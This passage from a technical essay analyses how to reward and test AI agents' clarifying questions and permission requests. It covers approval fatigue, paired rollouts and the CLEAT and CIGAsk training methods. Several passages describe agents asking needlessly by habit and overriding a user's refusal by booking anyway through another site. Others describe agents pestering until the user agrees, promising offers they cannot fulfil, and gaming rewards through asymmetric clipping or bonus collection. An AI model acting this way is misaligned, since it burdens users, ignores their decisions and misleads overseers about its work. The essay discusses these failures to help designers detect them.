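If a grader does not penalise mistakes that the user approved, the agent has another reason to ask, because asking passes the decision to the user. When a simulated user approves every request, asking never changes the result, so a reward based only on the result does not discourage it. The agent also gets no practice at responding to a refusal.

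### How habitual approval weakens the safeguard

These calculations assume that the user reads each request. Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

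The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most prompts. Even so, about five in six testers missed the dangerous command early in a session, when fatigue was least likely.

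Detection rates this low would change the result for the expensive ticket. Suppose the agent is about to buy the wrong non-refundable ticket 3% of the time, and each error costs 10:

| Share of errors the user catches | Expected saving per request | Net benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.300 | +0.200 |
| 17% | 0.051 | −0.049 |
| 5% | 0.015 | −0.085 |

The request is worthwhile only if the user catches at least a third of the errors. Requests about trivial actions can therefore make a request about an important one worthless.

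A trivial request does more harm than the interruption alone. If each interruption loses 0.1 points, fifty requests lose 5 points in total. If those requests also reduce the user's chance of catching a later error from 17% to 5%, and missing that error would lose 100 points, they add an expected loss of 12 points. A fixed penalty per question in the reward leaves out this additional loss.

A penalty that rises with each request in a session would discourage the agent most strongly from asking late in a long session, even if it was about to delete the only copy of a file. It is safer to raise the penalty only for requests about reversible actions that the user has already authorised, and not to count requests made before irreversible actions.

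Users who tire of the prompts may also switch them off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission prompts. Prompts about harmless commands had therefore led many users to give up protection from dangerous ones.

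An automatic check can remove many of these interruptions, but some confirmations are still necessary. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that such a check is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both discourage unnecessary check-ins. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic's model is being too cautious when it "checks in or asks clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to raise concerns before it starts a task rather than abandon it halfway. They also warn against encouraging excessive engagement, which would rule out teasers written only to prolong a conversation.

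Their document also argues against training a model to follow rigid rules. If a model must always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, it may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A rule to ask permission before every action could plausibly teach the same lesson. The agent might then become evasive in situations the rule wasn't meant for.

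OpenAI's Model Spec recommends agreeing at the start on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI warns that asking for several confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant summarises the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline in one message, then asks whether to proceed. One such question can replace separate requests about the flight, the hotel and the transfers. It also gives the user something specific to correct, as do the plans that Claude Code users often reject.

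In another example, a user wants to clear out old emails, and the assistant proposes to archive promotional messages instead of deleting them, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving makes mistakes easier to reverse, so the assistant has less need to ask about each message.

A designer could base the reward on which actions the user has already agreed to. The agent would lose reward for asking permission to take one of those actions, and lose more for taking any other action without asking. The designer would need to vary the agreed actions between training tasks. Otherwise, the agent could learn a fixed list of when to ask and ignore what the user had agreed to.

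Developers also control requests through instructions. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* reproduces a passage found in Claude Code's program files. The passage tells the agent that the user "is not watching in real time", so questions will block the work. The agent should carry out reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. It may still offer follow-ups once the task is done.

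This division broadly matches when a question is worth asking, but the assumption that the user isn't watching can be wrong. One user, Milco, was watching and had become frustrated with an agent that took directions nobody had approved, so Milco added a counter-instruction telling it to refer every open technical decision to the user. The original passage appears to apply only in some configurations, so other users may have seen different behaviour.

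OpenAI gives developers similar controls. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt for reducing clarifying questions and making the model persist with a task. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra notes that the model may still propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. Whether that is a fault depends on how serious a wrong guess would be.

### Testing whether requests are habitual

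A useful permission request depends on the situation, so a designer can look for habit by changing the situation. One test uses pairs of tasks that differ only in what a mistake would cost. In one version the ticket is refundable, and in the other it isn't. Suppose two agents ask for permission at these rates:

| | Refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 88% | 91% |
| Agent B | 6% | 89% |

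Agent A asks by habit, but it would look as careful as Agent B in a test that used only non-refundable tickets. The test should also vary what the user has authorised. An agent that still asks for permission after being told "Book it without checking with me" is ignoring the instruction, unless it has found a new problem. Agents can adjust to such instructions. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked far less often after the user told them to act.

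The wording of the requests gives further evidence. The designer can replace names, dates and amounts with placeholders, group identical requests and calculate each group's share of the total. The effective number of different wordings is

1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares).

If 80 of 100 requests are "Shall I go ahead?" and the rest use three other wordings 10, 5 and 5 times, the squared shares sum to 0.655 and the effective number of wordings is 1/0.655, or about 1.5. A sharp fall in this number during training suggests that the agent is settling on a formula.

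Repeated wording can help users recognise an important decision, as long as the confirmation names the action and its consequences. "Buy the $170 non-refundable ticket?" is useful even if the agent uses the same form every time, because it gives the user details to check, which "Shall I go ahead?" does not.

Varied wording can also hide a habit. An agent that loses reward for "Would you like me to…?" may switch to "If you want, I can…", which makes the same offer without a question mark. A list of penalised phrases can easily miss this change, and a filter that detects only questions would miss it too. The designer should therefore also group requests by meaning and count offers written as statements.

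The designer can also test the agent by having the simulator refuse some requests at random. If the agent asks "Shall I book the 16:15 flight?" and the user says no, it should stop, propose something else or ask what is wrong. If it books the flight anyway, the user's answer had no effect on what it did. An agent might also repeat the question until the user agrees, or make the same booking through another website, so the designer should check the final state of the system as well as the agent's next message.

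The refusals need to be plausible. If a simulated user refuses an action that the task requires and gives no reason, the agent may have no good option. Some refusals should therefore include a reason, such as "No, that's too late" in reply to a proposed flight. An agent that uses this reply will look for an earlier flight rather than apologise and propose another that is just as late.

A designer can test follow-up offers by accepting them and checking whether the agent delivers what it offered and whether the result is new. Newser reports that ChatGPT offered playlist links it could not provide, and MediaCat reports complaints that the information promised in teasers never appeared. An agent that often fails this test has learned to make offers without checking whether it can fulfil them.

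### The case for offers and routine confirmation

A follow-up offer can save time when only some users want more. Suppose extra detail takes a minute to read and 20% of users want it. Always including it wastes a minute for the other 80%, an average of 48 seconds per user. An offer might take everyone 3 seconds to read and make each user who accepts wait another 15 seconds, for an average of 6 seconds per user.

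With these figures, offering the detail is better when fewer than about 76% of users want it. Above that, the agent should include it in the answer. A very high acceptance rate may therefore mean that the agent is holding back something most people need. A very low rate suggests that the offer is useless to most users. A moderate rate is consistent with a useful offer, provided the agent can deliver what it promises.

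Offers may be especially useful to people who don't know what an agent can do. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, another post on OpenAI's forum, calls the endings artificial but says they could help less experienced users. It suggests making the behaviour optional. *Continuation prompt strategy* also lists advantages, including smoother work on technical projects, but concludes that the endings frustrate people who want a complete answer at once. Both posts are individual opinions, but they suggest that designers should measure how often users accept offers separately for new and experienced users.

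Asking for confirmation routinely can be worthwhile even when users rarely refuse. If 1 in 1,000 requests prevents an error with a loss of 1,000, each request prevents an average loss of 1, ten times the loss from asking a question in the earlier example. The risk of a mistaken payment or a deleted database may justify asking every time, as long as the requests are rare enough for the user to read them.

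A user may also want to approve each step while learning how an agent behaves. Digital Watch reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically, but also interrupt the agent more often when something seems wrong. They have replaced some step-by-step approval with watching and intervening. A new user may not yet know what to watch for. An agent that asks more at first and less as the user grants it more freedom would therefore suit both groups better than one that always asks equally often.

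## Comparing what happens with and without a question

Reading a conversation rarely shows whether a question improved the result, because the agent might have done just as well without asking. A designer can find out by running the same agent from the same point, several times with the question and several times without it, and comparing the average results.

### What an answer is worth

Recent papers on clarification usually credit the exact definition of value of information to a 1966 article by Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint it. The idea is slightly older, since *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites related definitions from 1959 and 1961. For a question with possible answers *y*, the formula is

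value = Σ *P*(*y*) × max E[*U* | *a*, *y*] − max E[*U* | *a*]

where *P*(*y*) is the probability of each answer, *a* is an action and E[*U*] is the expected result. Each "max" selects the best action, given the answer in the first term and without it in the second. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the formula to language-model agents. Their agent subtracts the question cost from the value of each candidate question, asks the best one if anything is left, and otherwise acts.

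Suppose there is a 60% chance that the Boston traveller must reach Chicago before noon, which only the 10:40 flight allows, and a 40% chance that the cheaper flight is right. If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is the 10:40 flight, which is right 60% of the time. If it asks, and the user's answer always shows which flight is right, this rises to 100%, so the question is worth 0.4. If both flights are on the same airline, a question about preferred airlines is worth 0.

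If asking is free, its value can't be negative for an ideal decision-maker, which could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves this and shows that the value is 0 for an agent that never changes its action in response to answers.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract, unsure of both its costs and its competitors' lowest bid. Learning its costs would raise its expected profit by 1/96 of a unit, and learning the lowest competing bid would raise it by 27/96. Learning both would raise it by 29/96, more than the two separate gains combined. The answers that fill the gaps in a *HiL-Bench* task are also more valuable together than the sum of their separate values.

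A question can also reveal a lot of information that doesn't help the agent. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent must predict *X*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The user also knows *W*, an unrelated number that is equally likely to be any of *K* values, where *K* is more than 2.

| The agent learns | Information gained | Best possible success rate |
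|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| *W* | log *K* | 1/2 |
| *X* | log 2 | 1 |

If *K* is 1,000, learning *W* provides about ten times as much information as learning *X* but doesn't help with the task. Rewarding information alone would therefore favour the useless question.

### How paired rollouts work

The formula assumes that the agent makes the best use of every answer. Paired rollouts measure what a particular agent achieves with the answers it gets:

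1. Run the agent on a task and stop at a point where it could ask a question.
2. Save the conversation, the state of every tool and file, and the simulated user's hidden goal.
3. Keep the policy fixed, so that training doesn't change the agent during the comparison.
4. Continue several times from this point with the question. The simulator replies, and the agent carries on to the end of the task.
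5. Continue several times from the same point without the question.
6. Score every rollout in the same way, average each branch and subtract.

If the agent books the right flight in six of eight rollouts with the question and two of eight without it, the question's measured value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Comparing past conversations that contain questions with those that don't would be misleading. Agents may ask more often on hard tasks, so useful questions could appear to cause failure. Starting two branches from the same point with the same hidden goal, one with the question and one without, removes this difference in difficulty.

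The designer should repeat the comparison with different hidden goals that fit the same conversation. In the 60/40 example, an agent that would otherwise buy the early flight gains nothing by asking a user who needs that flight, but one point by asking a user who wants the cheaper one. The average gain is 0.4, which matches the formula. Testing only one of these users would give the wrong value for an agent that can't tell them apart.

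The designer must also decide whether the agent in the branch without the question may still ask later. Huang and colleagues allow it, and call the resulting difference the *residual query value*. It measures what asking now adds to what the agent would have done otherwise, including any questions it would have asked later.

Suppose the booking agent succeeds 75% of the time if it asks about the deadline now. Left alone, it asks one step later and succeeds just as often. If the designer blocks that question throughout, it succeeds only 25% of the time. The residual query value is 0, but the answer itself is worth 0.5. The designer should use the residual value to decide whether to make the agent ask now. To judge whether the agent's own questions are useful, the designer should block them in the comparison branch, because otherwise an essential question could look worthless.

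### How much of the result is chance?

A handful of rollouts says little about one question. If the agent succeeds half the time in both branches and each has eight rollouts, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 ÷ 8 + 0.25 ÷ 8) = 0.25.

A useless question could easily appear to raise or lower the success rate by 25 percentage points. To detect a true improvement of 10 points with reasonable confidence, the designer would need about 200 rollouts in each branch, which would reduce the standard error to 5 points.

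Averaging over many points is much more precise. With 400 independent points, the standard error falls to 0.25 ÷ √400 = 0.0125, so an average improvement of 5 percentage points would be four times the standard error. The test can therefore be used to evaluate a policy with far less data per question than it would take to evaluate a single question. The points should come from different tasks, because ten points from the same conversation provide less evidence than ten from separate ones.

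The figure of 0.0125 covers only the chance variation between rollouts, but questions also differ in how useful they are. If their true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is about 0.02. The designer could reduce this error to about 0.015 without running more rollouts, by using two rollouts per branch at 1,600 points instead of eight per branch at 400.

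Picking the questions with the best scores is risky because some score well by chance. Among 400 worthless questions tested with eight rollouts per branch, about 15 would appear to raise the success rate by 50 points or more. Howard and Matheson's collection includes a paper on the same problem in auctions for oil leases, where the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the amount of oil. Designers should retest high-scoring questions with new rollouts before using them as training examples.

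Even a correct answer can make a single result worse. In Howard's bidding example, learning the company's costs lowers its profit 7 times in 32. A company that learns its costs are low will bid less, and earn less on a contract it would have won with a higher bid. One bad outcome after a question does not show that asking was a mistake.

### Reading positive, zero and negative values

A measured value needs a margin of error before it means anything. A value of 0 with a standard error of 0.25 is consistent with a very useful question or a harmful one. Once the estimate is precise enough, several explanations remain:

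| Measured value | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The answer supplied a fact the agent needed | State the fact in the original request, which should remove the benefit |
| Positive | The simulator revealed the solution or corrected the agent's plan | Repeat the test with a stricter simulator |
| Zero | The agent would have asked later anyway | Block the question in the comparison branch |
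| Zero | The agent ignores replies | State the fact in the original request and see whether results improve |
| Zero | The agent succeeds, or fails, whatever it is told | Look at the success rate in each branch as well as the difference |
| Negative | Asking used up reward or turns that the task needed | Remove the question cost and allow more turns |
| Negative | The reply was wrong, or the agent misused it | Replace the reply with a correct, plainly worded fact |

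Asking a question can't make an ideal decision-maker do worse on average if asking carries no penalty or other drawback. So if an agent reliably does worse when it asks than when it doesn't, and the designer has ruled out such drawbacks, the likely cause is a fault in the agent or the simulator.

A positive value is not always enough to justify a question. If the reward leaves out the user's time, a question that adds 0.03 to the reward is not worth asking a user who would give up 0.05 to avoid it.

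The average can also hide opposite results. An overall value of +0.05 could combine +0.20 on should-ask tasks with −0.10 on should-act tasks. Splitting 400 points into two equal groups raises the standard error of each to only about 0.018, so the designer can measure them separately. If the agent is using questions as an escape hatch, the value should be near or below 0 on should-act tasks where it often asks.

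### Training on the difference

CLEAT uses paired rollouts for training as well as measurement. At each point, a frozen language model lists up to six facts that might be missing, and a template turns a chosen fact into a question. Huang and colleagues then run five continuations: two without a question, two with one candidate question, and one with a different candidate question.

A small network called the *controller* learns to predict the residual query value of each candidate from the conversation, without access to the user's hidden goal. During training, its predictions steer one of the two choices towards questions with high predicted values. The other choice doesn't use the predictions, so a question that the controller has underrated can still be tried and found useful.

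These choices would over-represent some questions in training, so CLEAT reweights the results to match how often the policy would choose each question. It also never uses the controller's predictions as a reward, so the agent can't earn reward for a question just because the controller predicts it will be valuable.

In CLEAT, the advantage of a rollout with a question is its reward minus the average reward of the rollouts without one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can make a worthwhile question look harmful. CLEAT omits this division, so a question's average advantage equals its measured value.

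With so few rollouts, each measurement is very noisy. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 0.5 for the question with two rollouts and 0.61 for the question with one. The controller therefore has to learn from patterns across many points.

It also has to keep learning, because the value of a question changes as the agent improves:

change in value = change in the result with the question − change in the result without it.

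In one example, a user asks for a script that calculates an average from a data file but doesn't name the column. The untrained agent uses the first column. After training, the agent writes a script that lets the user choose the column by name, so there is less need to ask. In another example, a user wants "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copies this into a malformed search, while the trained agent finds a suitable itinerary.

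In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above 0, and repeats this after each reply. Once no prediction is positive, it hands over to the agent, which can still ask its own questions. This rule could cause needless questions. If all six candidates are worthless and the controller's errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one prediction will be above 0 about 98% of the time. A small penalty per question would help, but CLEAT includes one only when the benchmark does.

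### What CLEAT improved

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and compared it with 13 other methods in ten settings. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. The table shows six of them:

| Setting | CLEAT | GRPO | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 63.7 | 42.3 | 50.5 |
| Recognising incomplete instructions | 84.0 | 66.1 | 77.5 |
| Answering questions with missing information | 48.4 | 39.7 | 46.3 |
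| Airline customer service | 35.0 | 24.3 | 33.3 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Telecom customer service | 24.9 | 24.2 | 24.2 |

CLEAT's two largest gains over the best competitor are on scores that depend partly on asking. The travel score includes credit for drawing out the user's preferences, and the score for incomplete instructions measures whether the agent asked when it should have. The customer-service scores count only completed tasks, and there CLEAT beat the best competitor by 0.8 to 2.5 points. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, those leads could be due to chance, though it is encouraging that they all favour CLEAT.

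This also matters for the measured values, because CLEAT trains on the benchmarks' own scores. When a benchmark gives credit for drawing out a requirement, a question can have a positive residual value even if the final result is no better, so paired rollouts don't remove safe credit from a reward that contains it.

To test which parts of the method helped, Huang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time:

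| Version | Travel | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.7 | 35.0 | 24.9 |
| Controller used in training only | 59.5 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Controller not updated while the agent trains | 61.8 | 28.3 | 23.7 |
| Controller doesn't guide which questions to test | 56.2 | 26.7 | 22.8 |
| Information gain guides which questions to test | 61.0 | 23.3 | 20.8 |

The trained agent still did well on travel without the controller, so it had learned to ask questions and use the answers on its own. Updating the controller helped in all six settings tested, which supports the argument that values change during training. Choosing questions by how much they would reveal lowered the airline and telecom scores below those with no guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

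Access to the list of candidate questions explains little of the improvement. When GRPO used the same list, its travel score rose only from 42.3 to 44.8, while paired rollouts with a controller and no guidance reached 56.2. But on questions with a false premise, that version scored 57.3, below the 59.2 for GRPO with the list.

On the questions with missing information, CLEAT answered 48.4% correctly but established every missing point in only 34.9%, so some of its correct answers must have come from guessing or inferring what was missing. A designer who cares about both correct answers and establishing the missing information should measure them separately.

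### Estimating the value before asking

Paired rollouts need a hidden goal and a way to return to the same point, so an agent can't use them in a live conversation. *Rational Clarification* describes an agent that estimates the value from its own beliefs instead. In the question-answering experiments, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
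2. It proposes five questions and imagines how the user would reply to each under every interpretation.
3. It updates the scores after each imagined reply, drafts an answer and estimates how well that answer would satisfy the user.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of reading and writing the messages, is better than that of answering now.

This requires no training and can adapt immediately to a different penalty for asking. But if the true meaning is not among the agent's five interpretations, the agent may see no reason to ask. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue the first of several questions that are useful only together. Paired rollouts avoid both problems because the agent continues to the end of the task with a simulated user whose goal is set by the simulation, not guessed by the agent.

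The results are strongest on household tasks, where the user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With example user profiles in its prompt, the agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. Without the examples, the agent satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

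On ambiguous factual questions, the smallest model tested scored up to 0.553 out of 1 when it chose which questions to ask by their value, asking an average of 5.6. When it chose them by information gain, it asked up to 9.1 and never scored above 0.540. This supports the point of the *W* and *X* example in a realistic setting. However, the improvement over ordinary prompting was small. The same model scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions when it was only told to reason before acting.

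The experiments also compared asking with letting the user correct a wrong answer afterwards. When corrections were possible, the agent reached about 0.57 with a total of only 3.6 questions and corrections. A correction can replace a question when mistakes are easy to see and undo, as with a refundable ticket. In paired rollouts, the simulated user should be able to object to a result whenever a real user could. Otherwise, the comparison will exaggerate the value of asking first.

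### Early and late answers

The value of a question also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*. They turned off the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in the task. These are the shares of cases in which agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on short tool-use tasks:

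| When the agent received the fact | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent may be missing the goal (what to produce) or an input (which data to use). Learning the goal was valuable almost only at the beginning. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through a task is the first or second action. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring.

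The samples are small. The goal column covers about 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 78% to 39% is a fall from 14 successes to 7. The detailed results also contradict Gulati and colleagues' statement that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

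The study measures how much correct information helps at different times, not how much the agents' own questions help. Its runs also started afresh instead of branching from a shared point. It still shows why a designer should not dismiss a question because it had no value late in a task. Testing the same question earlier, before the agent commits to a plan, would show whether the question was unhelpful or only came too late.

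The models tested timed their questions poorly. In 100 sessions each of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

### Costs and blind spots

Testing 400 points with eight rollouts that include the question and eight that don't takes 6,400 continuations, and an agent's task may involve dozens of steps. CLEAT's full training budget allows up to 9,600 continuations, with five at each of 16 points in each of 120 updates. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* avoids the second set of rollouts by scoring a question with the user's reply removed from the context. Paired rollouts are more practical as a check at a few stages of training than as a reward for every question.

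The designer also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A folder of files is easy to restore, but a real payment or email can't be undone, so the designer needs to simulate these actions. Real users can't forget a question they have been asked, so with them the designer could instead randomly allow or withhold a type of low-risk question across similar tasks. This would estimate the average value of that type of question, but not the value of any one question.

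The measured value of a question depends heavily on the user simulator. A talkative simulator will make vague questions seem valuable, and one that checks each booking against its hidden goal will do the same for needless confirmations. Stricter simulators and tests with people can reveal these errors, but more paired rollouts with the same simulator will only make the misleading results more precise.

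If an agent ignores replies, even its best questions will have no measured value, and training may discourage them before the agent learns to use the answers. To avoid this, the designer can first train the agent on tasks that already include the user's answer, then measure the value of its questions again.

Rare harms are the easiest to miss. Suppose one permission request in 10,000 prevents a disaster that would lose 10,000 points. Each request is then worth 1 point on average, the same as a successful booking. But running eight rollouts without the request from each of 400 moments gives only 3,200 rollouts, with a 73% chance that none of them contains the disaster. In that case the request would appear worthless, and a reward based on the measurement would teach the agent to stop making it.

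For such cases, the designer can build tasks in which the dangerous action is likely, measure how often asking first prevents it, and multiply by a separate estimate of how often the danger occurs in real use. This method still covers only harms that the score includes. If a booking agent shares a passport number with the wrong company but buys the right ticket, a score based only on the ticket will be the same whether or not the agent asked permission first.

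## Removing the answer to see whether it mattered

Valuing a single question with paired rollouts requires running the agent many times. The *masked-answer test* takes much less compute and works on a finished conversation. The designer deletes the user's reply from the transcript, leaves everything else in place, and measures how the probability of the correct result changes.

In the Boston booking, the agent asks, "Do you need to be in Chicago by a particular time?" and the user replies, "By noon." The correct result is the 10:40 flight. A language model acting as the *scorer* reads the transcript and gives the probability that "the 10:40 flight" comes next. Suppose this is 0.90 with the reply and 0.30 without it. The reply's score is

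ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 = (−0.105) − (−1.204) = 1.10.

Scores are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A score of 1.10 means the reply made the correct result three times as likely. A reply that changes nothing scores 0, and a misleading one scores below 0.

Because logarithms compare ratios, they can rank replies oddly. A reply that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10 scores 1.61, while one that raises it from 0.60 to 0.95 scores only 0.46, although the second does far more for the agent's chance of success. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in agents that search for information. It measures how far the log probability still is from 0, its highest possible value, and rewards the agent according to the proportion of that gap it closes. Leaving out a small constant in the formula, the first reply would score 0.53 and the second 2.30.

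### How CIGAsk uses the test as a reward

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, from September 2026, builds the test into a training method called CIGAsk. The "CIG" stands for counterfactual information gain:

gain = log *P*(correct answer | transcript) − log *P*(correct answer | transcript without the reply).

The scorer is a *frozen reference model*, a fixed copy of the policy that training never updates. CIGAsk limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, then multiplies it by 0.3. Some replies in the flight example would earn these rewards:

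| User's reply | Probability without it | Probability with it | Gain | After the limits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By noon" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| "I have no preferred airline" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "By 6 pm", from a faulty simulator | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| "The meeting has moved to Friday" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The upper limit stops one surprising reply from dominating training, and the lower one protects the agent from a large penalty when the simulator makes a mistake. But unequal limits create a loophole. If one reply lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.10 and the next restores it, the agent has gained nothing, yet after the limits are applied the two scores add up to +0.60. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) guards against a similar trick in a system that retrieves medical documents. Its agent earns no reward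 for later improvements in retrieval if its first search didn't help, so it can't gain by starting badly on purpose.

CIGAsk deletes the reply but keeps the question, which matters when the question suggests the answer. Suppose the scorer gives the 10:40 flight a probability of 0.30 before the agent speaks, 0.80 after "Shall I book the 10:40 flight?" and 0.90 after the user says yes. Deleting the whole exchange would give a score of 1.10, but deleting only the reply gives 0.12, which is a fairer measure of what the user contributed.

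*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* deletes the whole exchange. It also tested a version that rewarded a high probability after the reply without subtracting anything, and average task success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. This drop is weaker evidence for the subtraction than it looks, because by the paper's own formulas the subtracted term is the same for every question sampled at a given point, so it should cancel when training compares those questions. The drop may come from chance, or from how that version scored a decision not to ask.

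CIGAsk's main experiments use *PACIFIC* (2022), a set of conversational questions about financial tables and text, some of them deliberately ambiguous. In one example, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, received only a restatement of the request, and gave the wrong number. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly. The strict user simulator, which pushed back on vague questions and never gave figures, contributed to this difference.

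The gain only ranks questions against each other, so it can teach the agent which question to ask but not whether to ask one. CIGAsk normalises the questions' rewards as GRPO does, but averages only over the questions in a group of five rollouts. If only one rollout contains a question, its reward equals the average and it gets no credit from this term, however useful it was. If there are two questions, with rewards of 0.33 and 0.27, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training discourages the second even though it was also useful.

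### The bonus for asking on ambiguous queries

A separate bonus covers the decision to ask. Each query in the training data carries a label that marks it as ambiguous (a should-ask task) or clear (a should-act task), and CIGAsk adds this amount to the final reward:

| | Ambiguous query | Clear query |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks at least once | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The agent does not ask | −0.3 | 0 |

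Write ρ for the size of the bonus and *s* for the chance that a query is ambiguous. On average, the agent earns

asking = ρ*s* − ρ(1 − *s*) = ρ(2*s* − 1)

not asking = −ρ*s*

gain from asking = ρ(3*s* − 1).

The bonus alone therefore favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds 1/3. Changing ρ doesn't move this threshold. If staying silent on a clear query earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be 1/2, so the lack of a reward for silence encourages asking. The threshold falls further when asking also improves the final answer. If a reply improves the answer by 0.4 on ambiguous queries and makes no difference on clear ones, the agent does better by asking whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds about 23%.

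The agent keeps the bonus even if its answer is wrong, and a vague question earns as much as a precise one. Whether the bonus encourages asking also depends on how many training queries are ambiguous. In PACIFIC, 16% are, so an agent that couldn't tell ambiguous queries from clear ones would earn more from the bonus by never asking. In AmbigNQ, another of the paper's datasets, 79% are ambiguous, so the same agent would earn the most by always asking. CIGAsk answered 51.1% of AmbigNQ queries correctly, up from 10.9% before reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that it had learned to tell when a question was necessary.

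### What the ablations show

The paper removed each term in turn and tested the results on 1,952 PACIFIC queries. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, from 0 to 1:

| Version (7B model) | F1 on all queries | F1 after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous queries | Ask rate, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
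| Without the information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus accounts for most of the asking. This fits the calculation above, in which the information gain gives no incentive to ask rather than stay silent. Each term raises overall F1 by 0.05 to 0.06 whether or not the other is present, so their benefits roughly add up. The scores after asking are harder to compare because each version asked about different queries.

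Information gain mattered more in a smaller 3B model. The versions with and without it asked questions at about the same rate, but F1 after asking fell almost to zero in the version without it. That version had learned to collect the bonus without learning to ask useful questions.

The effect on ask rates is too large to dismiss, but the effect on answers is less certain. All the reported results come from a single random seed, and the results for different bonus sizes jump around:

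| Size of the bonus | F1 on all queries | Ask rate, ambiguous queries | Ask rate, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.702 | 68.1% | 17.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 78.9% | 18.8% |

Bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave worse answers than no bonus. Perhaps only a narrow range around 0.3 works, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce this pattern, and differences of 0.05 in the ablations would then mean little. The paper also justifies its choice of 0.3 with results from the same queries it uses for its main result, which may make that result look better than it would on new data.

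### Questions the user never had a chance to answer

Some of the agent's questions were malformed, most commonly in two ways. In what the paper calls *self-completion*, the model wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it, without waiting for the user. In *declarative reformulation*, it restated the query instead of asking anything. CIGAsk subtracted 0.3 for a malformed question, but this did not eliminate these failures. Removing the bonus roughly doubled the failure rate among the questions that remained.

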